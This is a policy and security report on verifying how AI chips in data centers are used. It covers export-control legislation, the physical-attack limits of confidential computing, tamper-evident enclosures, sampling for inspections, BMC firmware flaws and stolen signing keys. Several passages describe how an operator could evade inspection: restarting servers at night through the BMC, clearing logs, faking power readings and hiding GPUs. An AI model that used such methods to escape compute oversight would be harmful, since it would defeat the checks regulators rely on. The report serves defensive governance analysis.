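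Accounts of the bill differ on who would choose among these options. Rehman reads the March 2026 text as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department, while the Heritage Foundation says companies would choose their own method and Commerce could require a second one. The difference matters because a company with something to hide would presumably choose the check that reveals the least. Rehman also objects that the text requires only "periodic" audits, which an operator could prepare for if it knew the dates.

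The bill doesn't provide for enforcement through the chip. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the bill requires a kill switch or geofencing. A chip that stopped answering location signals could therefore keep working, and the government would have to investigate by other means.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Foster plans a stricter bill under which advanced GPUs would need a license to operate. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on November 30 that AI-focused cloud companies outside the United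 States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

The House passed its version of the annual defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The same month, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures, which Beijing condemned (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

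On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed to attach them to the defense bill. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final defense package. If the March wording survives, the Commerce Department will have up to a year after enactment to require the checks, and will have to require them only "to the maximum extent practicable".

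## Why does a chip's guarantee depend on who controls the building?

The companies that make the example server's processors design them mainly to withstand hostile software. Their guarantees exclude many physical attacks, so whoever controls the building has to keep attackers away from the hardware. In the governance example, that is the operator.

### What the vendors leave to the data center

AMD's 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP, the technology behind the company's confidential virtual machines, covers attackers who remove the memory chips and read them elsewhere. It excludes attacks on the memory connection while the virtual machine is running. AMD's reason was that such attacks are "very complex" and require a lot of local access and resources.

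Intel's promises are less clear. In a white paper on TDX, Intel claims protection against "limited forms" of physical attack on memory, including capturing or modifying its contents, but not against replay, in which an attacker puts old contents back. Intel (2025) wrote in an October notice that the memory encryption in its servers offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against someone with physical access. An additional integrity mode on recent Xeon processors helps against some of these attacks.

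NVIDIA aims to stop basic physical attacks, including those that use interposers on memory or the PCIe link. An interposer is a device inserted into a connection to read its traffic. But Nertney and Mandakolathur leave it to the CPU vendors to protect the server's main memory, and both AMD and Intel exclude attacks with memory interposers. A customer who read only NVIDIA's goals could easily think that someone had promised to stop these attacks.

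In 2025, two research groups showed that the excluded attacks had become cheap. Both groups attacked on the board, between the CPU and its memory. According to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, WireTap used about $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs. Battering RAM, which cost under $50, could read and write SGX-protected memory. The Battering RAM group reported that its attack could potentially compromise AMD's confidential virtual machines too, and AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigation. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers confirmed no software or firmware update could fix the weakness.

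Vendors sometimes address attacks that they exclude from their guarantees. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates against a different physical attack, even though it considered the attack out of scope (AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists the updates). The attack could have let an intruder run code on AMD's security processor. The flaw was in firmware, so AMD could repair it in chips already in use.

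To defend against WireTap, The Hacker News (2025) relayed advice to keep servers in secure physical environments and choose cloud providers with independent physical security. Intel tells relying parties to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. The security writer Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these technologies are supposed to guard against physical access. His objection is fair for anyone who bought the technology to avoid having to trust the data center, although AMD didn't break a promise, since it had published its exclusion five years earlier.

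The vendors' advice works for a hospital that trusts its cloud provider. An inspecting party can't rely on the building in the same way, because the operator employs the guards and holds the keys, and the locks that keep burglars out also let the operator open a server unobserved.

### Where to put the physical boundary

The alternative is a physical boundary that the operator can't cross unnoticed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers boundaries ranging from a single chip to an entire data center. The table applies these options to 10,000 GPUs, in servers of eight or racks of 72.

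| Boundary | What is inside | What must cross it | Cooling | Repair | Boundaries to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Computing circuits and a built-in security processor | All memory traffic, links to other chips, power | Unchanged | Replace the chip | 10,000 |
| One GPU | GPU, its memory and a guarantee processor | NVLink and PCIe traffic, power, heat | Heat or coolant passes through a small enclosure | Replace the sealed unit | 10,000 |
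| Server | Eight GPUs, two CPUs, their memory and the network card | Network traffic, power, coolant or air | Pipes or vents pass through the wall | Replace the server or open it under supervision | 1,250 |
| Rack | 72 GPUs, their CPUs and the switches between them | Network traffic, power, coolant | Pipes pass through the wall | Use built-in spares or open it under supervision | 139 |
| Room | All of the racks | Cables, power, coolant, staff, spare parts | Unchanged | Technicians work inside under observation | One, with several entrances |

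Data that crosses a boundary needs encryption, or someone outside can read or change it. Petrie and Aarne very roughly estimate that encryption on an H100 would take the equivalent of about 11% of the chip's computing power for all traffic between the die and its high-bandwidth memory, about 3% for NVLink traffic, and about 0.5% for PCIe traffic. A boundary around the GPU and its memory therefore avoids the largest overhead, and one around an eight-GPU server can also keep the NVLink traffic inside.

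Putting the security processor on the chip's die makes its signals very hard to alter, since an attacker would probably need a focused ion beam, a laboratory machine for editing circuits. But only the chip's designer can put one there, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that redesigned chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) proposals of 2025 mostly put the boundary around one GPU or a small group. In the design that Petrie and Aarne consider more robust, the guarantee processor sits on the data path into and out of the enclosure. It can read the traffic, encrypt it for approved recipients and sign statements about it, so the inspecting party doesn't have to trust everything inside the GPU. The processor could be much smaller than the GPU. To spot-check one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell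 chip by recomputing its work, it would need roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

A replacement network card could do this job without a redesign of the GPU. It could also check what the GPU is computing by reading its memory directly, but NVIDIA's confidential mode, which protects tenants' data, blocks outside devices from doing this. That mode would have to change before this kind of guarantee processor could make such checks. Ansari adds that a single guarantee processor is easier to harden than thousands of security blocks but creates a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the result that at least two agree on, though they warn that one compromised processor might then be enough to sabotage the chip.

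An enclosure around the GPU leaves the CPUs and their memory outside, where the WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks took place. The guarantee processor would so have to produce its evidence without relying on the CPU's reports. If the evidence comes from a confidential virtual machine instead, as in the example server, the enclosure has to surround the whole server.

The smaller enclosures are awkward to cool. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so a wall between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the cooling plate is inside the enclosure, either coolant has to pass through the wall or a sealed loop has to transfer heat to a second loop outside. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest openings filled with metal foam, which lets air through but blocks a straight line of sight to the chip.

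Repairs are a bigger problem for larger enclosures. Ideally, nobody would open an enclosure after sealing it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. That implies at most about 360 hardware faults, or one for every 2,400 days of a single GPU's work. At that rate, a server with eight GPUs would have a fault about every 300 days, and a rack with 72 would have one about every 33 days. Many of these faults probably need only a restart, but a rack that nobody can open would still need spare GPUs inside. Spares are easier to use in NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in a grid like the one linking Google's chips, where a failed chip disrupts the routes around it.

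Larger boundaries are quicker to design because they don't have to fit one model of chip, and there are fewer of them to check. However, a single breach of a rack exposes 72 GPUs, and a larger wall has more places for a flaw. A room-sized boundary has to let people through every day, so its reliability depends on watching what they do. Boundaries can also reinforce each other. For example, a locked and monitored room makes it harder to bring in the tools needed to open a chip's enclosure.

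No enclosure for a whole AI server is ready to install. Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing one among the open engineering problems. A guarded room is the option in the table closest to existing practice.

### Tamper evidence and the problem of timing

Inspectors of nuclear materials use seals and round-the-clock cameras to detect tampering, and Petrie and Aarne think both could be fairly simple to adapt for tamper-evident enclosures. A tamper-proof enclosure has to respond before the intruder reaches the chip. In the flexHEG designs, sensors in the wall detect a break, and a separate circuit wipes the signing keys or permanently disables the GPU. The sensors need a battery because an intruder could otherwise cut the power first.

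In April 2025, four small devices built to resist tampering held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody had publicly broken them. But they protect cryptographic processors, which need far less cooling than AI chips. Petrie and Aarne also expect that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they find it hard to estimate the cost per device.

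Whether tamper evidence deters a cheater depends on whether the cheater minds being caught. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to get away with it, from overt ones, who don't mind being caught. A company that wants to keep its license, or a state that wants to stay in a treaty, is a covert adversary, so a high chance of discovery may be enough to deter it. Altering thousands of chips one at a time would also be slow and expensive, as Ansari argued, even for a state.

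False alarms also do less damage on a tamper-evident enclosure, where they send an inspector on an unnecessary trip. On a tamper-proof enclosure, a false alarm could destroy a GPU that would cost about $30,000 to replace, going by Baker and colleagues' estimate for H100s. Governments would presumably also worry that a rival could set off the tamper response on purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping that response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

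Tampering may be discovered too late, an objection Petrie and Aarne accept for guarantees about future use. If a state openly leaves a treaty and removes every guarantee processor, the other parties learn nothing new from the broken seals. The enclosures would have to disable the chips to prevent their use.

An operator can also finish a covert violation before anyone finds it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 GPUs in 56 days. If inspectors came every six months, an operator who started a similar run just after one visit could finish it and copy the model elsewhere about four months before the next. Nobody can reliably recover every copy of a file, whereas nuclear inspectors who find diverted uranium can at least try to recover it. The time between inspections would have to be shorter than the shortest violation worth preventing, which gets harder to achieve as training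 becomes more efficient.

Petrie and Aarne suggest having each enclosure send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that inspectors could investigate as soon as a signal stopped. This shortens the delay, but the enclosure then needs working sensors and a protected signing key, which make it much less simple than a seal.

Tamper evidence therefore seems adequate for the operator's claim about the past month, if the penalty for a broken seal is large. It is poorly suited to a promise that certain chips will never train a model above some size, or to cases where a single breach does all the damage, such as when an intruder can steal a model by opening one machine.

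### How many units to inspect

Inspectors don't have to open every enclosure. If a fraction *p* of the units has been altered and they examine *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one altered unit is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the units are altered and 300 are inspected, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered unit is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 inspections do about as well for 100,000 GPUs as for 10,000.

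Sampling works best against large violations. If an operator altered 2,048 GPUs, enough for a training run the size of DeepSeek's, in a fleet of 100,000, about 2% of the fleet would be altered. Inspectors would need to examine only about 145 GPUs for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If the operator altered just ten GPUs out of 10,000, a sample of 300 would include an altered one only about 26% of the time, and inspectors would need to examine about 2,600 to reach 95%.

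The formula also assumes several things about the inspection:

- **The choice is random.** The operator must not be able to predict or influence which units the inspectors examine, or have time to restore a unit after they choose it.
- **The list is complete.** A GPU that the operator never declared can't be in the sample.
- **Every chosen unit is available.** Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could alter a small number of devices and report them as "lost". If inspectors accept a 1% loss rate without question, that 1% could be exactly the altered units.
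- **Alterations leave visible traces.** If an inspector notices only half of the altered units examined, the 95% falls to about 78%, and reaching 95% again takes about 600 inspections.

Innocent damage can also cause false alarms. If shipping or maintenance leaves suspicious marks on 1% of enclosures that nobody has tampered with, a sample of 300 will include about three of them. The inspectors then need a second test, such as a laboratory examination, before they can accuse anyone.

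The share of seals that inspectors must check depends on the size of the boundary. With 139 sealed racks, an operator might need to alter only one, which would give it 72 GPUs. The chance of finding that rack equals the share of racks inspected, so inspectors would have to examine 133 of them to have a 95% chance, and might as well examine them all. A boundary around each GPU requires many more seals but lets inspectors check only a small share of them. A boundary around a whole room leaves nothing to sample, so the room needs continuous surveillance.

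### Chips that vouch for the building that protects them

Sampling requires a complete list of units, and the chips could supply one. Each GPU signs a report with its own identity, and the verifier counts the identities. But those reports are reliable only if nobody has opened the hardware and taken its keys, which depends on the security of the building. To show that the building is secure, the operator provides access logs, camera footage and an inventory that lists every GPU in its place. The GPUs' reports confirm that inventory, so the evidence for the building's security depends partly on reports that are reliable only if the building is secure.

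Suppose the operator opens the example server, extracts its keys and moves the eight GPUs to an undeclared site. A small computer left in the rack uses the keys to answer every request. The inventory still lists eight GPUs, and the operator's own access log shows that nobody came near them. All of this evidence is consistent but false. Rowe's rule against circular measurement, which excludes two processors that measure only each other, also applies to a chip and a building.

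Intel's advice to platform owners has the same weakness. Intel suggests that an owner can identify the platform certificates it holds to show which machines it controls, "and thereby their physical protection". This can work for a cloud company because its customers already have some other reason to trust it, and Proof of Cloud depends on similar trust. When the owner is the party under inspection, the certificate shows only that the machine belongs to someone who may want to open it.

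The missing evidence has to come from outside the operator's control, and it has to look different if the operator has tampered with the hardware. So more reports from the chips, or more cameras run by the operator, wouldn't help. Several kinds of evidence do come from outside the operator's control, but they don't always reveal tampering.

The manufacturer's shipping records, kept in a chip registry like the one Ansari describes, can show that the operator left GPUs off its list, but not whether someone has opened a listed GPU. A power meter outside the fence measures the site's total consumption, but the eight missing GPUs would use at most about 10 kilowatts of the roughly 12 megawatts used by a fleet of 10,000, or less than 0.1%.

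People are another source of evidence. Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A whistleblower could report tampering that meters and registries miss. The likelihood of that depends on how many people know about the tampering and how loyal they are. Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in modifying cars to pass emissions tests. Altering thousands of GPUs might also involve dozens of people, but two trusted technicians could open one server.

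The most direct way to avoid this circular reasoning is for the inspecting party to examine the hardware before the operator has been alone with it. An inspector checks the server, records the identities of its processors, and closes it with a seal that the operator can't reproduce. If the inspector returns and finds the same seal intact, the server's keys are probably still inside, and its reports from between the visits are worth believing. The inspecting party can then start from what it saw for itself, and doesn't have to rely on the building's records to prove that the chips are safe.

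A seal's protection depends on its quality, and attackers have reportedly defeated some Cold War designs. A seal also leaves in place any hidden change made during manufacture, and it can't help the inspector find hardware that the operator never showed them. To find that hardware, the inspector would have to look beyond the declared building, for example with the infrared imaging that Ansari describes, which can detect undeclared data centers by their heat.

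## What can a server's management controller undo?

An operator can change a lot about a sealed server without breaking the seal. Nearly every server has a baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators control the machine over a network. Someone in another city could use the BMC to switch the example server off, start it with different software or replace some of its firmware.

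### A separate computer on the board

The BMC has its own processor, memory, operating system and user accounts. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a conference talk by the founder of the security company runZero, describes how it connects to the rest of the server. Anyone who logs in to the BMC can control the server's power and its console (the screen and keyboard). The administrator can also attach a virtual USB drive for the server to start from and install new firmware in the server's flash memory.

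The BMC also collects readings from the server's sensors and queries the power supplies, network card and GPU board for their descriptions. Moore found no authentication on the bus that carries the answers, so a counterfeit part could send a false description. Signed SPDM reports can provide that authentication, but only for parts that support them.

The BMC runs while the rest of the server is off because the power supply feeds it through an auxiliary line. It starts as soon as someone plugs the server in, before the CPUs run any code, and it stops only when someone cuts the mains power. Data centers rely on this, since a technician would otherwise have to walk to every server that crashed.

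Administrators reach the BMC through its own network port or one it shares with the rest of the server. Sharing a port can expose the BMC by accident. After a configuration reset, a BMC can pick up an address on whatever network the shared port connects to (Kerner 2026, *Out of band, out of mind*).

Malware on a BMC is hard to remove. The BMC stores its firmware and accounts in its own flash memory, so they remain when an administrator reinstalls the server's operating system or replaces its disks. Updating the firmware may not remove the malware either, because an infected BMC can report the new version without having installed it. Moore cites iLOBleed, malware that researchers found on HPE's controllers in 2021, which faked firmware upgrades and stayed in place.

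NVIDIA's recent GPU boards have a management controller too, called the HGX Management Controller (HMC). Mondoo's vulnerability record *CVE-2025-23337* describes a flaw in the HMC on GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. The flaw could let an administrator of the server's baseboard management controller (BMC) gain administrator access to the HMC, and then perhaps run other code on it or tamper with its data. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced a software update for both controllers that September.

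The flaw scored only 6.7 out of 10 for severity, partly because an attacker first needs administrator access to the BMC, which the operator of the example server already has. Severity scores are generally a poor guide for an inspecting party because flaws that require privileged access score lower.

### Which guarantees survive

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is hostile if an intruder has taken it over or if its operator uses it to cheat. An intruder needs a security flaw or a stolen password, but the operator often needs neither, because a BMC normally lets its operator restart the server and choose its software.

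Confidential computing should keep a tenant's secrets safe in both cases. In the threat model in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an attacker can change GPU settings through the BMC, install different firmware on a GPU and move GPUs between virtual machines. NVIDIA designed the GPU's own protections to withstand all three.

In 2019, researchers showed that some HPE and Dell controllers could read the server's main memory without its operating system detecting it. The CPU encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory, so a controller that reads it this way should get only ciphertext.

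Other guarantees hold up less well. The table assumes that the example server's BMC is hostile for the whole month that the operator's claim covers.

| Guarantee | What the BMC could do | Does the guarantee survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The model and data stay secret | Interrupt the job | It should |
| GPU reports describe the firmware correctly | Withhold a report | Yes, for reports that arrive |
| The log of the declared job is accurate | Cut a session short | Yes, for entries already signed |
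| Nothing else ran | Restart the server with other software | No |
| Power readings are correct | Send false readings | Only with a separate meter |
| The inventory is complete | Leave out a part | Only with an independent list |
| Security updates are in place | Skip an update and report it as done | Only for parts that sign their own measurements |
| The server's event log is complete | Delete entries | Only with a protected copy elsewhere |
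| Licensed chips can keep working | Block license messages or cut the power | No |

Suppose that on ten nights the operator ends the confidential session at 10 p.m., uses the BMC to start the server from a virtual drive, and trains an undeclared model until 6 a.m. That gives the operator 640 GPU-hours. The signed reports from the daytime sessions are genuine. The BMC's event log should show the restarts, but the operator can clear it. In most of the firmware Moore examined, an account one level below administrator can restart the server, choose what it starts from, and clear the event log.

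Power readings could expose the night jobs. Eight B200 GPUs at full load draw about 9.6 kilowatts, so 80 hours would use about 770 kilowatt-hours. If the inspecting party gets its readings from the BMC, the BMC could report that the server was idle. A meter on the server's power cable would show the actual power use, unless the operator controls that meter too. Rack power strips often have their own management computers, and Moore's scan found 875 power distribution units responding on the public internet.

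An inventory from the BMC could leave out an undeclared ninth GPU, and the signed reports from the other eight wouldn't reveal it.

CNAS has proposed blocking a chip until its owner installs a security update. This check could rely on the GPU's signed measurement of its own firmware, which would reveal a false report from the BMC about that firmware. But the BMC could misreport its own firmware without being detected unless another component had measured it.

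Under Petrie's off-switch proposal, a BMC couldn't forge a license to keep an unlicensed chip running, but it could stop a licensed chip by blocking the renewal. An operator has no reason to do this to its own chips, but a rival state might. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, a compromised BMC can give lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet of devices, so the damage might extend beyond one server. If inspectors treat missing reports as a sign of cheating, an intruder could also make an honest operator look guilty by blocking its servers' reports.

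### Flaws found since 2025

Attackers have exploited BMC flaws in real attacks. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware that let a remote attacker bypass the login. runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* lists NVIDIA, Dell and Lenovo among the many manufacturers that have used MegaRAC. In *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on HPE's Cray XD670, an AI server with eight GPUs. The flaw appeared after AMI had patched a similar one, and Eclypsium couldn't yet tell whether the earlier patch was incomplete or another change had caused the new flaw.

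On June 25, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited (CISA, 2025). Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that it was the first BMC flaw in the catalog. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists a July 16 deadline for applying the manufacturer's mitigations or, if there were none, stopping use of the product.

A login flaw mostly helps intruders. The inspecting party should worry more about flaws in the checks on BMC firmware, because an administrator can use them to install firmware that the manufacturer never approved. Supermicro, a large server manufacturer, has had several:

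- In January 2025, it told customers about a flaw, found by an NVIDIA researcher, that let attackers get malicious firmware past the signature check.
- In July, Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) reported that the fix was insufficient. The security company's scan found hundreds of Supermicro products with this flaw or two related ones.
- Later that year, Supermicro issued a second fix. It also repaired another flaw that Binarly had found, which defeated the root of trust protecting the BMC's firmware as well. SecurityWeek's *Patch Bypassed for Supermicro Vulnerability Allowing BMC Hack* reported no sign that anyone had exploited either flaw.
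- In January 2026, GCVE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026) recorded yet another bypass found by Binarly, on one motherboard, along with a fixed version. This may have been a separate mistake rather than a third failure to repair the first.

According to Binarly, at least one of these attacks required administrator rights on the server or its BMC, rights that the operator has. An operator who installed its own firmware on the BMC could make it send false sensor readings and logs, and report that it runs an approved firmware version.

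In August 2026, Moore presented 123 confirmed findings, which runZero had combined into 35 draft advisories covering eight manufacturers. Kerner described the flaws as largely unpatched at the time, and TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported that runZero was withholding the details until manufacturers had fixed the flaws. On September 15, the runZero blog post *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC that let attackers bypass the login and gain extra privileges. TechSpot lists NVIDIA systems derived from OpenBMC among those affected by Moore's findings.

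Moore relied heavily on language models in this work, using 38 billion tokens in a month. An operator could run a similar search on its own hardware and would have no reason to tell the manufacturer what it found.

The scans also found many BMCs exposed to the public internet, 83,659 according to Moore's slides and more than 86,000 according to TechSpot. TechSpot reports that 54% of these had at least one critical flaw, compared with nearly 29% of the 126,761 BMCs that runZero examined inside corporate networks.

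One of the most common problems dates from 2013. IPMI, a protocol for managing servers remotely, lets someone who hasn't logged in obtain data that can be used to guess a password. TechSpot reports that as many as 75,000 BMCs remained vulnerable, but Moore's slides show only 24,129 hosts that returned such data. A separate scan from May 2026, reported by BTW Media, found a similar number, 24,650 addresses. IPMI's specification requires this behavior, so no patch can fix it without violating the specification, and Moore advises administrators to switch IPMI off where they can.

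Some of these machines run AI workloads. Kerner reports that some of the affected devices held a million dollars' worth of GPUs behind a web login with no password. The May scan found two exposed systems at a GPU provider, which later fixed the problem.

These counts are weak evidence about the largest AI data centers, which have good reasons to keep their BMCs off the internet. But if inspectors find altered firmware on a BMC, the counts make it more believable when the operator blames an intruder. The inspectors may not be able to tell from the firmware alone who installed it.

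### Checking the controller itself

The most direct defense is secure boot for the baseboard management controller (BMC), starting from a root of trust in a separate chip or in a protected part of the BMC's chip. Cloudflare signs its BMC firmware and has extended its secure boot chain to the BMC because the BMC is the first device to receive power.

A root of trust protects a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) from untrusted firmware only if someone turns it on. Binarly ran untrusted firmware on the BMC of one Supermicro board by rewriting its flash memory directly. The BMC's chip supported a root of trust, but the result indicated that Supermicro hadn't enabled it. An inspecting party therefore can't treat a data sheet that lists the feature as proof that it is enabled.

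Signature checks also need rollback protection, because old firmware still has a valid signature and an operator could reinstall it to bring back a known flaw. TechSpot reports that attackers with limited access can install older, vulnerable firmware on some systems. A version counter that can only go up prevents this, but it also stops an honest operator from returning to an older version if an update makes its servers crash. Neither measure helps if someone steals the manufacturer's signing key.

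Open firmware lets the inspecting party read the code for itself. Eclypsium's *OpenBMC Security in Practice* describes OpenBMC as a common codebase for servers from different manufacturers. JessFraz's *Commit to Memory* describes u-bmc, a smaller project that leaves out IPMI so that attackers have less code to target.

Open code can still have serious flaws, as the September disclosure showed, and manufacturers that share the code can share the flaws. Lutra Security's *IBM OpenBMC Code Execution* (August 2026) recorded a flaw in the update process of IBM's version that could let a BMC administrator run arbitrary code. Publishing the code also doesn't show which code a particular BMC is running, so the inspecting party needs a measurement from the machine to find out.

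InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* recommends putting BMCs on dedicated management networks, and runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* gives similar advice. This helps against outsiders, but not against the operator's own staff, who run the management network. There are also other routes to the BMC. Moore found that software with full control of a server can often command the BMC from inside the server without a password. In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* disclosed a flaw in Ironic, a program that cloud companies use to set up physical servers. A user with permission to deploy a server could send commands to its BMC through Ironic, without direct access to the management network.

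Composite evidence could also include the BMC. In the token design by Sun and colleagues, the BMC could have its own entry beside those for the GPUs and the network card. The root of trust that checks the BMC at startup would have to supply the measurement, because altered BMC firmware could report the approved version. The verifier would also have to treat a missing BMC entry as a failure, especially if the BMC collects the reports.

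Even a BMC with approved firmware and perfect evidence will restart the server at 10 p.m. if the operator orders it to. To expose the night jobs, the inspecting party needs a record of restarts that neither the BMC nor the operator can change. One possibility is a counter inside each GPU that goes up at every reset and appears in the GPU's signed reports. If the counter rose by 20 during the month and the operator had declared two restarts, the inspecting party would have reason to investigate, because hardware faults are too rare on a server of this size to explain the other 18.

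The counter wouldn't show what the GPUs did between resets. It also wouldn't help if the operator removed the GPUs' keys, so the server would still need a seal or an enclosure.

### Who could require these defenses

Server manufacturers decide whether to include a root of trust for a board's BMC and whether to enable it. NVIDIA can set requirements for the HMC on its own GPU boards. Large customers can demand both in their contracts, but InfoQ warns that sometimes neither a company's infrastructure team nor its security team takes responsibility for BMCs. A customer that is also the operator being inspected has little reason to ask for evidence that could be used against it.

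Existing US rules are meant to keep intruders out. CISA's catalog includes the AMI flaw because the flaw puts federal agencies at risk, and Moore's history of BMC security mentions a June 2023 directive that gave agencies 14 days to remove exposed management interfaces. Neither the catalog nor the directive requires a private operator to give an inspector evidence about its BMCs.

A law about chips could fail to cover the BMC. The Chip Security Act is about exported chips, but the BMC is usually on a board from a server manufacturer that didn't make the GPUs. To cover it, a regulator would probably have to set conditions for the whole server, and a treaty would need similar terms. The conditions could require an enabled root of trust, a list of firmware versions that the inspecting party accepts, and a signed BMC measurement in every set of evidence. Binarly's test showed that some boards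 already have chips that support a root of trust, so the first condition might not always require new hardware.

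## What is lost when a signing key is stolen?

Secure boot and attestation both rely on digital signatures. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key made it. If a thief copies the key, the thief's signatures pass every check that the owner's would, even when the server's hardware is working properly.

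### The keys behind the guarantees

The example server depends on several private keys held by different parties. Publishers use driver-signing keys to sign drivers, the software that controls devices, so that an operating system can check who published them. When such a key is stolen, news reports usually say a "certificate" was stolen, but the certificate is public and the thief needs the private key that goes with it. A firmware-signing key is used to sign the code that secure boot lets a chip run. Each device has an attestation key for signing reports, and the vendor's certificate authority certifies those keys. The vendor also signs the reference values that verifiers use. Under the off-switch proposals, a regulator would also hold a key for signing operating licenses.

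| Key | What a thief could make others believe | Who is affected | How to repair the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-signing key | Malware is a genuine driver | Computers that still accept the certificate | Revoke the certificate or update the operating system |
| Firmware-signing key | Altered firmware has the vendor's approval | Every chip that accepts the key | Update each chip to reject the key; replace chips that can't |
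| One device's attestation key | A false report came from that device | Anyone relying on that device's reports | Revoke its certificate; usually replace the device |
| Certificate authority's key | An imaginary device is genuine | Every verifier that trusts the authority | Set up a new authority and certify the genuine devices again |
| Reference-value key | Unapproved firmware is acceptable | Every verifier that uses those values | Revoke the key and sign the values again |
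| License-signing key (proposed) | A chip has permission to run | Every chip that accepts the regulator's key | Update each chip, or replace it if the key is fixed in silicon |

Recovering from a stolen key is much easier when the verifier checks the signature than when the chip does. If someone steals the key for reference values, the verifier can stop accepting it without touching the operator's hardware. But chips check the signatures on firmware and licenses, so the fix has to reach every chip, and the operator may prefer that the chips keep accepting the old key.

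A stolen firmware-signing key can also undermine attestation, depending on how the chip is designed. The ConnectX-9 network card derives its attestation keys from a hash of its firmware, so altered firmware would produce different keys even if its signature was valid. AMD's server processors tie their attestation keys to the firmware's version number instead. A thief with AMD's signing key could sign altered firmware with a high version number, and the processor would supply the keys for that version.

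If someone steals a certificate authority's key, the vendor may not have to replace any chips. The devices' own keys are still secret, so a new authority can certify them again. However, the vendor needs a reliable record of which keys belong to genuine devices, or it might also certify keys the thief created.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a chip-licensing design that could be delivered as a firmware update. Each license is for one chip and a set number of clock cycles. The example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Anyone with the regulator's private key, which signs the licenses, could write one for any chip and any number of cycles, so smuggled chips could run indefinitely.

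In this design, the manufacturer has to guard a key as well as the regulator. Anyone with the manufacturer's firmware-signing key could sign firmware that skips the license check. Petrie notes that an attacker could steal that key or persuade an employee of the manufacturer to introduce a backdoor.

### The 2022 theft from NVIDIA

In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's corporate network. The group claimed to have stolen 1 terabyte of data, and it released about 150 gigabytes, including two code-signing certificates that attackers later used to sign malware. The most authoritative account is *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major cyber incidents. It calls the victim only "a technology company", but the press reports it cites are about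 NVIDIA.

NVIDIA confirmed that the thieves took employee credentials and some proprietary information, in a statement quoted in FOX Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*. SecurityWeek reported that roughly 71,300 employees were affected. The leaked files also contained source code and documentation for GPU drivers, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022).

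Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that VeriSign had issued both certificates, and that one expired in 2014 and the other in 2018. Windows still accepted them for signing drivers because Microsoft had made an exception in 2015 for drivers with certificates from before July 29 of that year, to keep old devices working. Within hours of the first warning, a researcher found malware that carried NVIDIA's signature, including a tool for extracting passwords from memory. All the samples found at that point used the certificate that expired in 2014. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* describes a malicious driver that attackers signed with a stolen NVIDIA certificate.

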